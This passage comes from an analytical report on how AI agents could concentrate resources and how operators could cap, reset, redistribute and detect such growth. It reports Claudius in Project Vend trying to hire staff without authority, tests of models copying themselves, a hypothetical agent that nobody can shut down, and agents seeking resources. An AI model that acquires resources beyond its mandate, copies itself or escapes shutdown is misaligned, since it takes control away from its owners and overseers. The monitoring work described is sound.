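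People who bought the tokens lost $191.7 million overall, while the top 1% of wallets that made a profit took 81% of all gains. Those wallets belong to traders, not to the agents. Concentration also appears among the platforms that launch agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that Virtuals Protocol has about 90% of the combined market value of 13 projects. It attributes this to network effects, because trades in agents' tokens on the platform pass through Virtuals' own token. If that is right, each new agent strengthens the platform, whether or not the agent makes money.

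### Acquisition that nobody requested

In Project Vend, the agent Claudius made one clear attempt to acquire something without permission. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It gave up when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius sought this labour as a clumsy response to the reported theft, not as part of a plan to build up resources.

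Allen and colleagues consider a more serious possibility, which they call an unstoppable autonomous agent. It might control a crypto wallet and pay for its own computers, and nobody could shut it down. Someone could build one deliberately, or an agent could escape from its test environment and copy itself. The table separates what they report as shown from what they treat as a risk.

| Possibility | Evidence in the review |
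|---|---|
| Agents pay without approval each time | Shown, and possible without a blockchain |
| A model copies itself on the same machine | Shown in tests |
| A model copies itself to outside computers | Models completed many of the steps in tests, but not the whole process |
| An agent that nobody can shut down | A risk, with no example described |
| Agents seek resources whatever their goals | A theoretical argument about which strategies are useful |

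Identity checks were a particular obstacle when models tried to copy themselves onto outside computers. Allen and colleagues expect agents' abilities to keep improving quickly, so the third row may change soon. These tests measure what a model can do, and a model that can copy itself might never do so without being asked.

To estimate a bias from such incidents, we would need to know how often agents had similar opportunities and how much they kept. An agent that doubled its budget through an unauthorised act once every 69 cycles would have a δ of 0.01, the same as one that gained 1% every cycle. Ruling out the first pattern with 95% confidence would take about 200 cycles without an incident. If we don't know how many cycles passed without an incident, one or two striking incidents could fit almost any rate. Companies also choose which incidents to publish, and an operator who discovers an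 unauthorised gain may take it back.

### What the records allow us to estimate

| Record | Cycle length | σ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 payments | Unknown | No estimate | No estimate |
| Project Vend | Unknown | No estimate | No estimate, though the concessions suggest a negative value |
| Alpha Arena | Under a day, measured here per day | About 0.11 | Too noisy to estimate |
| Hong Kong contest | Under a day, measured here per day | About 0.015 | No estimate, though no two models differed by 1% a day |
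| Project treasuries | Unknown | Deposits and withdrawals distort it | No estimate |

Payment records show how fast money can move, but not how fast it can grow. In one group that Ling and colleagues traced, money returned to a central address 16 seconds after leaving it, but it had earned nothing on the way, so this was not a full cycle.

Trading records could reveal a small δ if market volatility were low enough. It would take about 1,000 days at Alpha Arena's volatility, but fewer than 20 at the Hong Kong contest's, to distinguish at two standard deviations between two agents whose growth differs by 1% a day. The agents would need the same model, tools and starting money, and instructions that allowed them to stop once they had enough.

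## Limits, resets and redistribution as brakes

Even if competition does not erode an agent's advantage, whoever runs the marketplace or sets the company's budgets can change how holdings grow. A cap limits what an agent may hold or use. A reset clears holdings at regular intervals. Redistribution collects part of everyone's holdings and returns it in equal shares. Each rule's effect on the growth equation is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide who counts as a holder, who should administer the rule, and how to keep large holders from leaving.

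### Caps

Suppose that ordinary budgets grow by 5% per cycle, no agent may invest more than 200 units at once, and uninvested money earns nothing. An agent with 200 units gains about 10 in the next cycle, and so does an agent with 2,000. Above the cap, budgets grow by a fixed amount each cycle instead of a fixed percentage. The standard biased agent, with δ = 1%, gains about 12. Once all 1,000 agents have reached the cap, the biased agent's share of the total levels off at about 0.12%. Without a cap, it would reach half of the total after about 690 cycles.

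A ceiling on holdings stops an agent's growth once it reaches that level. If the ceiling is a fixed sum, everyone eventually reaches it, and the whole economy stops growing. A ceiling of ten times average holdings avoids this, although someone has to keep recalculating it. The standard biased agent's share would then stop rising at 1% of the total, after about 230 cycles.

Neither ceiling works if it applies to each instance and an owner can launch more of them. Fifty instances, each at a 1% ceiling, together hold half of all resources. An owner can also get around the 200-unit limit by starting a new instance whenever the existing ones are full. The group then keeps growing by 5% per cycle, and goes from one instance to about 1,100 in 140 cycles. A cap works only if it applies to whoever controls the money, which is usually the owner.

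Progressive taxes have the same weakness. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* examines AITRAP, a contest that takes 25% of an agent's first 200 credits of daily earnings, 50% of the next 200 and 75% of anything above that. An agent that earns 1,000 credits in a day keeps 400, but an owner who split the same earnings evenly among five agents would keep 750. Daily earnings reset at midnight, so an agent could also reduce its tax by spreading its earnings over several days.

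### Resets

If every agent returns to the same budget every T cycles, a biased agent's holdings can never be more than e^(δT) times a typical rival's. With a reset every 30 cycles, its lead peaks at about 3% when δ = 0.1% and 35% when δ = 1%. Resets also limit concentration caused by luck. At σ = 0.1, the largest of 1,000 holders would begin to dominate through luck alone only after about 1,400 cycles, far longer than the 30 cycles between resets.

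However, an agent can keep some advantages when its money disappears. A good reputation brings in business on the first day after the reset, and stored data makes the agent better at its work. A contract signed beforehand can pay out afterwards. An agent can also lend out its money just before the reset and collect favours later. This is realistic, since some agents in Zhang and Shang's worlds made loans and traded votes for access to work without being told to. If agents know the date of the reset, they all have a reason to turn their money into something that will survive it.

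Suppose these advantages let the agent keep a fraction u of its logarithmic lead at each reset. Over successive resets, the lead builds up to δT/(1−u). The table gives the agent's greatest lead over a typical rival, assuming a reset every 30 cycles and no effect from luck.

| Part of the lead that survives | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 35% |
| Half | 6% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 20 times as much |
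| All | no limit | no limit |

Some advantages that survive a reset are worth keeping. Tomašev and colleagues propose signed digital certificates of an agent's track record, which it could carry between platforms. These would help buyers avoid bad sellers, but they would also preserve an agent's lead after its money was reset. Erasing the certificates too would leave buyers without that track record.

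### Redistribution

If an operator collects a fraction τ of every agent's holdings per cycle and returns it in equal shares, the biased agent's share changes at the rate

s' = δ·s·(1−s) − τ·(s − s₀),

where s₀ is an equal share, or 0.1% among 1,000 agents. The first term is the gain from the bias. The second is the agent's net payment, because it pays in τs and gets back τs₀. The table shows where the share settles if δ is 0.1%.

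| Redistribution rate τ per cycle | Final share of the biased agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 50% |
| 0.09% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.11% |

As with the oligarchy in the yard-sale model, the outcome depends mainly on whether τ or δ is higher, so the threshold lies near τ = δ. Even with τ below the threshold, the agent would take a long time to become dominant. At τ = 0.05%, it needs about 11,000 cycles, or 30 years of daily cycles, to reach a quarter of the total.

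An operator who doesn't know δ would want to set τ well above any plausible value. But a rate of 1% per cycle is very high if cycles are short. With daily cycles, it would take about 97% of an agent's holdings in a year. A wealth tax of 1% a year is less than 0.003% per daily cycle and would hardly restrain a δ of 0.1%.

Limiting concentration caused by luck may require a higher rate τ than limiting concentration caused by bias. A τ of 0.11% would keep the biased agent to about 1% of the total, but the steady-income model implies that with σ = 0.1 the top 1% of agents would still hold about half of the total.

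Redistribution can also slow growth. Dos Santos (2026), in *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model*, adds two costs to a random-growth model with a tax whose revenue is shared equally among everyone. In one version the tax lowers the average return, and in the other administration uses up part of the revenue.

For example, suppose holdings would grow by 5% per cycle without a tax, and the tax is 1%. If each percentage point of tax lowers growth by 0.4 points, total holdings after 100 cycles are about a third smaller than they would have been. If growth is unaffected but a fifth of the revenue is lost, they are 18% smaller. The lost revenue also weakens the brake, so τ would have to exceed 0.125% to restrain a δ of 0.1%. It is hard to guess how much a tax would slow growth for AI agents. An agent might work equally well whether or not it keeps the proceeds, but its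 owner might give it less money to work with.

Dos Santos also finds that if the tax lowers returns enough, raising it further makes inequality worse, because luck becomes larger relative to average returns. This happens only under extreme assumptions. In the main example, inequality starts to rise once the tax takes 56% of all holdings per cycle, and by then total holdings are shrinking by about 62% per cycle. Under the model's equation, a higher tax can worsen inequality only if each point of tax lowers growth by more than about 1.05 points, so a 5% tax would wipe out growth of 5%.

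### Who receives the money

Redistributing equal shares per agent gives owners an incentive to launch more agents. Suppose there are 999 other agents, and the owner of the agent with δ = 0.1% adds 999 almost empty copies of it, so that half of all recipients belong to this owner. With τ = 1%, the owner's share of all resources reaches a quarter within about 70 cycles, compared with about 5,800 cycles without redistribution, and eventually rises to about 52%.

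Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying shares only to agents whose controllers can prove that they are unique human beings. BrightID checks a person's connections to other verified people, and Worldcoin scans the person's iris. Such proof would stop one person from claiming a thousand shares, unless others lent or sold their credentials. It would not prevent a single lineage from running most people's agents, or settle what a company should receive.

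*Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) examines a case in which redistribution has no effect on inequality because each agent receives money in proportion to what it already holds. Other rules favour the rich, such as one simulated in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), under which agents that invest more receive more. When holdings were unequal at the start, a few of the richest agents gained a large fraction of all wealth. In a test run, eight agents had more than ten times the average. The exponential distribution of the ordinary kinetic model would seldom produce even one such agent among 1,000.

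### Equal budgets in a separate economy

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose sharing scarce resources through equal budgets instead of taxes. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for computing power, data, specialised tools or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division of resources.

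Dworkin's test is whether anyone would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. If one agent spends 80 of its 100 credits on computing power and 20 on data, while another does the reverse, their purchases differ. But each could have bought what the other did at the same prices, so neither user has reason to envy the other.

Giving users equal starting credits does not itself change how holdings grow. If users receive credits only once and can reinvest them, a biased agent still pulls ahead. Tomašev and colleagues mention releasing and refreshing credits over time. This would be a reset if old credits expired whenever new ones arrived. If old credits stayed valid, the new ones would be additive income, which limits the tail of the distribution only if it keeps pace with reinvested gains.

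Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better or do more with what they buy. If an agent gets 20% more value from the same budget, it is 20% ahead in every round. This advantage compounds only if the agent can exchange the extra value for more credits. They also note that people without agents would need another way to take part.

The special currency would also help separate the agents' economy from the human one. Limits on exchange would stop a rich owner from buying more credits and an agent that dominated the auctions from using its credits to buy property elsewhere. Separation limits the effects of concentration on the human economy but does not prevent concentration within the agents' economy. The separation cannot be complete, because a fully sealed economy would be useless to people. No company can create it alone, because any participant can open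 its own connection between the two economies. Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilot projects, such as managing a university's energy use, but don't report a test of the auction.

### Spending mandates

Owners can already cap what an agent spends from their accounts. One method is AP2, a payment protocol that Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its owner is absent:

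1. The owner signs "open mandates", digital documents that set conditions for the purchase and the payment. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.
2. The agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant signs the final order.
3. The agent signs "closed mandates" for that order with its own key.
4. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment mandates before releasing them, and the merchant checks the purchase mandates before completing the order.

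Conventional software must make these checks, not a language model. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent from reusing one unless the first attempt failed.

These mandates limit how much an agent spends on a task, but not how much it accumulates. An owner who signs twenty mandates for $1,000 each has authorised $20,000. AP2's mandates also don't limit what an agent earns from others and keeps in its own wallet, and version 0.2 does not cover an agent that passes its authority to another. However, an agent that only shops for its owner has little chance to accumulate money, because the money stays in the owner's account until the purchase.

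Merchants and banks also need a way to recognise agents and read their instructions. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the alliance is developing standards from AP2 and a Mastercard system for recording what users have approved. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International said they would work together to identify agents, but each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). As of October 2026, EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, was still developing a way to show what a customer has authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

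### When the rules changed

On 19 October 2026, while agents were competing, the AITRAP arena replaced its tax bands of 0%, 50%, 95% and 98% with milder ones of 25%, 50% and 75%. Two days later it raised several rewards and changed how some agents chose their actions. The top four agents' share of activity scores fell from 97.2% on the day of the tax change to 49.4% six days later, or to 56.7% if agents that may share an owner are counted together. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, whose first author created the platform, cannot separate the effects of these changes.

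The top ten agents still held more than 92% after the changes. One explanation in the study is that the tax applied to agents that wrote new entries, while agents with earlier entries kept earning in proportion to the number of additions those entries attracted. Such a tax would do little against compounding because it exempts the rewards of past success.

The announced rules also differed from those in the code. The platform had promised ten times the reward for certain additions, but its code typically multiplied the reward by 2.85, and only if four conditions were met. Anyone who relied on the announcement to predict concentration would have used the wrong numbers.

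Zhang and Shang's experiment offers a cleaner comparison. Assigning work at random kept energy more equal than having an elected agent assign it, but random assignment left work unassigned on 2.7 more days per world on average, and the longest period an agent went without work was 1.5 days longer. Capacity limits also have some experimental support, since the most popular carrier in Ezaki and colleagues' freight market lost business once its trucks were full.

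### Lost efficiency and opting out

A common objection is that brakes hold back the agents that make the best use of resources. Economists call the resulting loss the price of fairness. Capping an agent's holdings does not reduce total resources if the agent gains only by winning bets against others, but if it is more productive than they are, the cap leaves resources with agents that use them less well.

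Suppose the standard biased agent's edge comes entirely from higher productivity. When it reaches half of the total after 690 cycles, total holdings are about twice what they would have been if every agent had grown at the ordinary rate. A cap that held every agent to that rate would therefore roughly halve total holdings at that point, but the capped economy, growing by 5% per cycle, would reach the same level 14 cycles later. The delay lengthens after that, because the more productive agent makes up a growing share of the uncapped economy. The delay would be shorter if other agents could copy or rent the better method.

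Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem. An agent outside a redistribution scheme neither contributes nor receives anything, so with δ = 0.1% it would reach half of the total after about 6,900 cycles, just as it would without the scheme. The largest holders also have the most to gain from leaving. At τ = 1%, an agent with ten times the average budget loses a net 0.9% of its budget per cycle to the scheme, nine times what it would gain from a δ of 0.1%.

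One reply is to require agents to join the scheme before they can do business. Tomašev and colleagues describe proposals to revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, or even to ban transactions with unregistered agents. This works only if agents need the customers and suppliers inside the scheme. A company can more easily impose a quota on all the agents it runs, but it can't impose one on its competitors' agents.

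Owners also have a reason to join a redistribution agreement before they know whose agents will do well. With σ = 0.1 and no redistribution, a typical agent falls behind the total by about 0.5% per cycle while holdings are spread across many agents. Redistribution protects it from being left behind by a few lucky agents. The owners of those lucky agents will later want to leave, so the agreement has to bind them from the start.

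## Detecting concentration early

An operator has to notice that holdings are concentrating before it can set a cap or a tax. The largest share gives a late warning. Without luck, an agent with δ = 0.1% among 1,000 agents that start equal takes 6,900 cycles to reach half of the total, and its share stays below 10% for the first 4,700. But it outgrows its rivals by the same 0.1% in every cycle, so the operator can detect the bias from growth rates while the share is still tiny.

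### Growth by size and type

Suppose an operator records every agent's budget in every cycle. A regression, which fits a formula to many observations at once, can then separate the effect of an agent's size from the effect of its type:

ln(w_next/w) = a + b·ln(w/w̄) + d·B + e.

Here w is the agent's budget, w̄ is a typical budget, B is 1 for agents of the suspected type and 0 for the rest, and e is luck. The coefficient a is the growth of an ordinary agent with a typical budget, and b describes how growth changes with budget. The coefficient d is the suspected type's extra growth at any budget, so it estimates δ. Under the growth rule dw/dt = r·w^β, b is roughly r(β−1) when β is near 1, so b = 0 means β is 1. If ordinary budgets grow by 5% per cycle, b = −0.005 means β is about 0.9.

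The operator has to define the type, for example by the model an agent runs on, before looking at growth. If the operator labelled the fastest growers as biased, d would automatically be positive. Skill also raises d, so a test for acquisitiveness needs agents of similar ability.

Omitting type overstates the effect of size on growth, because agents with a lasting edge become large and also keep growing fast. *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated networks with a true attachment exponent of 0.5. A method that ignored differences in fitness estimated the exponent at about 0.85, while one that estimated fitness and the exponent together gave 0.56. *PAFit* (2017) describes software for such joint estimates and reports an estimate of 0.52 in a similar test.

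Omitting age can have the opposite effect. In a network of physics papers, *Estimating the dynamics of kernel-based evolving networks* found an exponent of 0.85 from citation counts alone and 1.14 after allowing for age. The model's long-run outcome changes when the exponent crosses 1.

Even a careful regression may not separate the effect of an agent's size from the effect of its type. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) shows that if fitness varies widely, a network in which only fitness matters grows just as it would under preferential attachment. Giving randomly chosen agents extra budget, as proposed earlier, avoids this problem because chance then determines which agents are larger.

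Errors in the records can also look like diminishing returns. Suppose β is really 1, but each recorded budget is off by a random 5%. An agent whose budget is recorded too high in one cycle seems to shrink in the next. If log budgets are as spread out as luck with σ = 0.1 would make them after 100 cycles, the estimate of b would be −0.0025 and β would appear to be 0.95. The operator can avoid this by measuring size by the budget from one cycle earlier, provided that the errors are independent.

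When holders grow because others choose them, *Choosing to Grow a Graph* (2018) provides the equivalent method. It treats each new link as a choice among the available nodes and estimates how much popularity and other traits affected that choice. All these methods work best with dated records. *Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot* (2021) found no satisfactory earlier method for recovering the growth rule from a single snapshot. *Identifying time dependence in network growth* (2020) notes that most studies assume the rule stays the same over time. But a platform can change its ranking system overnight, so an operator should estimate the coefficients separately for each period.

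### How much data a small bias requires

For two equal groups of agents, the standard formula for comparing averages gives the number of observations needed in each group:

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(σ/δ)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1%, n is about 157,000 agent-cycles, or 157 cycles with 1,000 agents in each group, which is about five months of daily cycles. A single agent would need 19 years to reach half of the total through the same bias alone. An operator could therefore detect a model's bias long before one of its deployments became dominant.

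The number of biased agents matters a great deal. The table extends the calculation to smaller groups, using assumed values, not published results.

| Agents with the bias | Cycles to detect δ = 0.1% | Cycles to half of the total | Cycles to detect δ = 1% | Cycles to half of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 2,000 | 157 | start at half | 2 | start at half |
| 100 of 1,000 | 870 | 2,200 | 9 | 220 |
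| One of 1,000, suspected in advance | 79,000 | 6,900 | 790 | 690 |
| One of 1,000, found by testing everyone | 240,000 | 6,900 | 2,400 | 690 |

The times given for an agent to reach half of the resources leave out luck, which typically causes a delay. Even with that delay, a lone biased agent would reach half before a test of all agents could detect it. To detect a lone agent, an operator would do better to check its logs for unneeded quota requests and extra tasks, or to test many copies of the same model separately.

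Copies of one model may share their luck, which makes each copy less informative. If any two agents in the same group have results with a correlation of ρ, and the two groups' luck is independent, the 157 cycles become

157·(1 + 999ρ).

At ρ = 0.01 the test takes about 1,700 cycles, and at ρ = 0.1 about 15,800, more than twice the 6,900 cycles that the biased agent needs without luck. Using a million agents in each group instead of 1,000 would shorten the test at ρ = 0.1 by only about 1%. Luck that affects both groups equally cancels out, so the operator should run both groups in the same market at the same time. That leaves only luck specific to one model, as when all its copies make the same bad bet.

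### Tails, top shares and ranks

An operator that doesn't know which agents to suspect can watch the whole distribution instead. The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, measures the exponent α of a Pareto tail from the k largest holders:

α = k / [ln(w₁/w_(k+1)) + ln(w₂/w_(k+1)) + … + ln(w_k/w_(k+1))],

where w₁ is the largest holding, w₂ the second largest, and so on. The standard error is about α/√k. If the 50 largest of 1,000 agents give an α of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. In a pure Pareto distribution, the top 1% would hold 71% of the total at the lower end of that interval and 11% at the upper end.

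The estimator also returns a value when there is no Pareto tail. If 1,000 equal agents differ only in luck, with σ = 0.1, their holdings are lognormal. The estimate for the top 50 would fall from about 2.4 after 100 cycles to 1.2 after 400, even with no bias.

Top shares also rise through luck. In the same population, the share held by the ten largest agents would grow from 1% at the start to about 9% after 100 cycles and roughly a third after 400. A rising top share suggests more than luck only if it exceeds the share in simulations with the same σ and no bias.

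In very small populations, even the current level of inequality is a poor guide to concentration. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, the Gini coefficient for activity scores fell from 0.582 to 0.577 in about two and a half days. The 95% interval from resampling the arena's 22 seats is about 60 times as wide as that fall. The platform also did not keep the leaderboard from before its tax change, so the effect of that change on the top ten's share can't be determined.

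Rank persistence, the correlation between holders' ranks at two dates, shows whether the same agents stay on top. It can rise through luck alone, because larger gaps between holders take longer to close. With σ = 0.1 and no bias, the correlation between ranks 100 cycles apart would be about 0.69 when measured from cycle 100 and 0.89 when measured from cycle 400. With only 22 agents, the 95% interval around 0.89 would be about 0.75 to 0.95.

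A short observation period can also mislead. In Regmi and colleagues' 26-week run of a simulated town, the Gini coefficient rose slightly in the first two weeks before it fell, so a two-week run would have shown rising inequality.

Repeating the same market can help distinguish luck from advantage. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* points out that two populations can have the same level of inequality while favouring entirely different songs. If one model's agents finish first in most repetitions, they probably have an advantage. A single Gini threshold may not suit every model, because in the same study the average Gini was 0.53 for reasoning models and 0.40 for the others even when the listeners could not see one another's choices.

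Checking more often produces more false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Tightening the level to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 1%, but each test then needs about twice as much data. An alarm that is wrong about bias may still be right about concentration, since an agent that holds half of all resources through luck has as much purchasing power as one that holds half through bias.

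### Linking accounts to holders

These measures mean little until someone decides which accounts belong together. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments looked far more concentrated when wallets were grouped by apparent operator. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Such a record would let a monitor add up holdings by deployment, lineage or owner.

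ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes its three registries, which cover identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Researchers can use an agent's payout address to find the income it receives through x402. But each identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a good record may pass to a new owner who runs a different model.

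Many registered agents also do little or nothing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) examined the registry in August 2026 and found 20,922 identities that advertised a service through MCP, a common way of connecting AI models to tools. It could link them to only 605 wallets, 445 of which were active.

| Observer | What it can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone reading a public ledger | Each wallet's balance and transfers | Who controls the wallet, and whether an AI agent or a script uses it |
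| Model provider | Which customers use which model | What those customers' agents hold |
| Operator | Its own agents' budgets, quotas and logs | Its rivals' agents |
| Bank or card company | The account holder's name and payments | Which instance made a purchase, unless the payment identifies it |

Even public payment data are incomplete. Dune's *Agentic Payments* covers x402 and the blockchain payments made through Stripe and Tempo's protocol, but not the protocol's non-blockchain payments. Totals can also mislead. According to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), almost all of the $2.6 billion passed through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

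Concentration on a public ledger can be monitored regularly, as *Crypto-Microeconomics* (2026) does for Bitcoin. It groups addresses into entities, sorts these into classes such as individuals and services, and tracks each class's Gini coefficient and top shares every month. It counts only entities with a positive balance, which would hide failures among AI agents. If half of all agents went bankrupt and the rest held equal amounts, the Gini would be 0, instead of 0.50 with the bankrupt agents included.

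### How existing authorities watch for concentration

American competition agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption. A merger between firms with market shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab points (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*), so a 20% firm that buys a 5% firm adds 200 points.

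This test would miss small purchases. An owner with 30% of all resources who bought one ordinary agent, with 0.1%, would add only six points, and could keep making such purchases without any one of them adding 100 points. American law also requires advance notice of large acquisitions, but generally only above $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *Revised Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds And Filing Fees Take Effect February 17, 2026* (2026). None of the crypto treasuries described earlier came close to that. The law's way of measuring a company's size is more useful for agents than the threshold, because it includes everything the company's ultimate parent controls.

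An agent that grows by reinvesting never triggers a merger review. European competition law can apply later, if the agent becomes dominant and its owner abuses that position. Under the European Commission's guidelines of September 2026, dominance is "generally unlikely" below a market share of 40% (Mondaq, *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines*, 2026). For mergers, a separate draft classes shares below 10% as low and those from 25% to 40% as "material" (Greenberg Traurig, *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, 2026).

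Financial rules often require disclosure at lower levels. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose the stake. Under the Basel Committee's international standard, banks report any exposure to one client, or to a group of connected clients, that equals at least 10% of the bank's core capital. Clients can count as connected if one controls the other or if one's failure would probably cause the other to fail. The second test could also apply to deployments that depend on one model.

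The next table shows when an agent with δ = 0.1% would pass some of these levels, without luck, if each level applied to the agent's share of all resources.

| Level | Cycles from a 0.1% share | Part of the time to half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% share | 4,000 | 57% |
| 10% share | 4,700 | 68% |
| 30% share | 6,100 | 88% |
| 40% share | 6,500 | 94% |
| Herfindahl index of 1,800 | 6,600 | 96% |

Thresholds for the Herfindahl index should also apply only above a minimum number of holders. *BLAST* (2026), which simulates language-model agents trading radio spectrum, treats an index above 0.25 as high concentration. Four agents with equal shares have an index of 0.25, so in a market with one seller and three buyers, any inequality in their shares would push the index above the threshold.

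### Measurements worth publishing

An operator could publish the following figures for each resource without revealing individual balances, and a regulator could combine them across operators. The readings are suggestions based on the calculations above, not established standards.

- **Extra growth by model, at a given size, with its margin of error.** Two separate periods in which the whole interval lies above zero would justify an investigation. If the estimate also exceeds the redistribution rate τ, the existing brake is too weak to stop the bias.
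- **The effect of size on growth.** An interval for β that lies entirely above 1 would justify a review of any rule that favours large holders, such as quotas based on past use.
- **The largest shares by lineage and by owner, including holders that failed.** A share above 5% would justify asking who controls the resources, whatever the cause. A top-ten share higher than in 99 of 100 simulations with luck alone would justify a search for the cause.
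- **The share of new resources that goes to new holders.** A fall towards zero would mean that newcomers no longer dilute small advantages.
- **The share of resources in accounts with no verified owner.** If this exceeds the largest known holder's share, an unknown holder could be larger, and verifying owners should come before any conclusion from the other figures.
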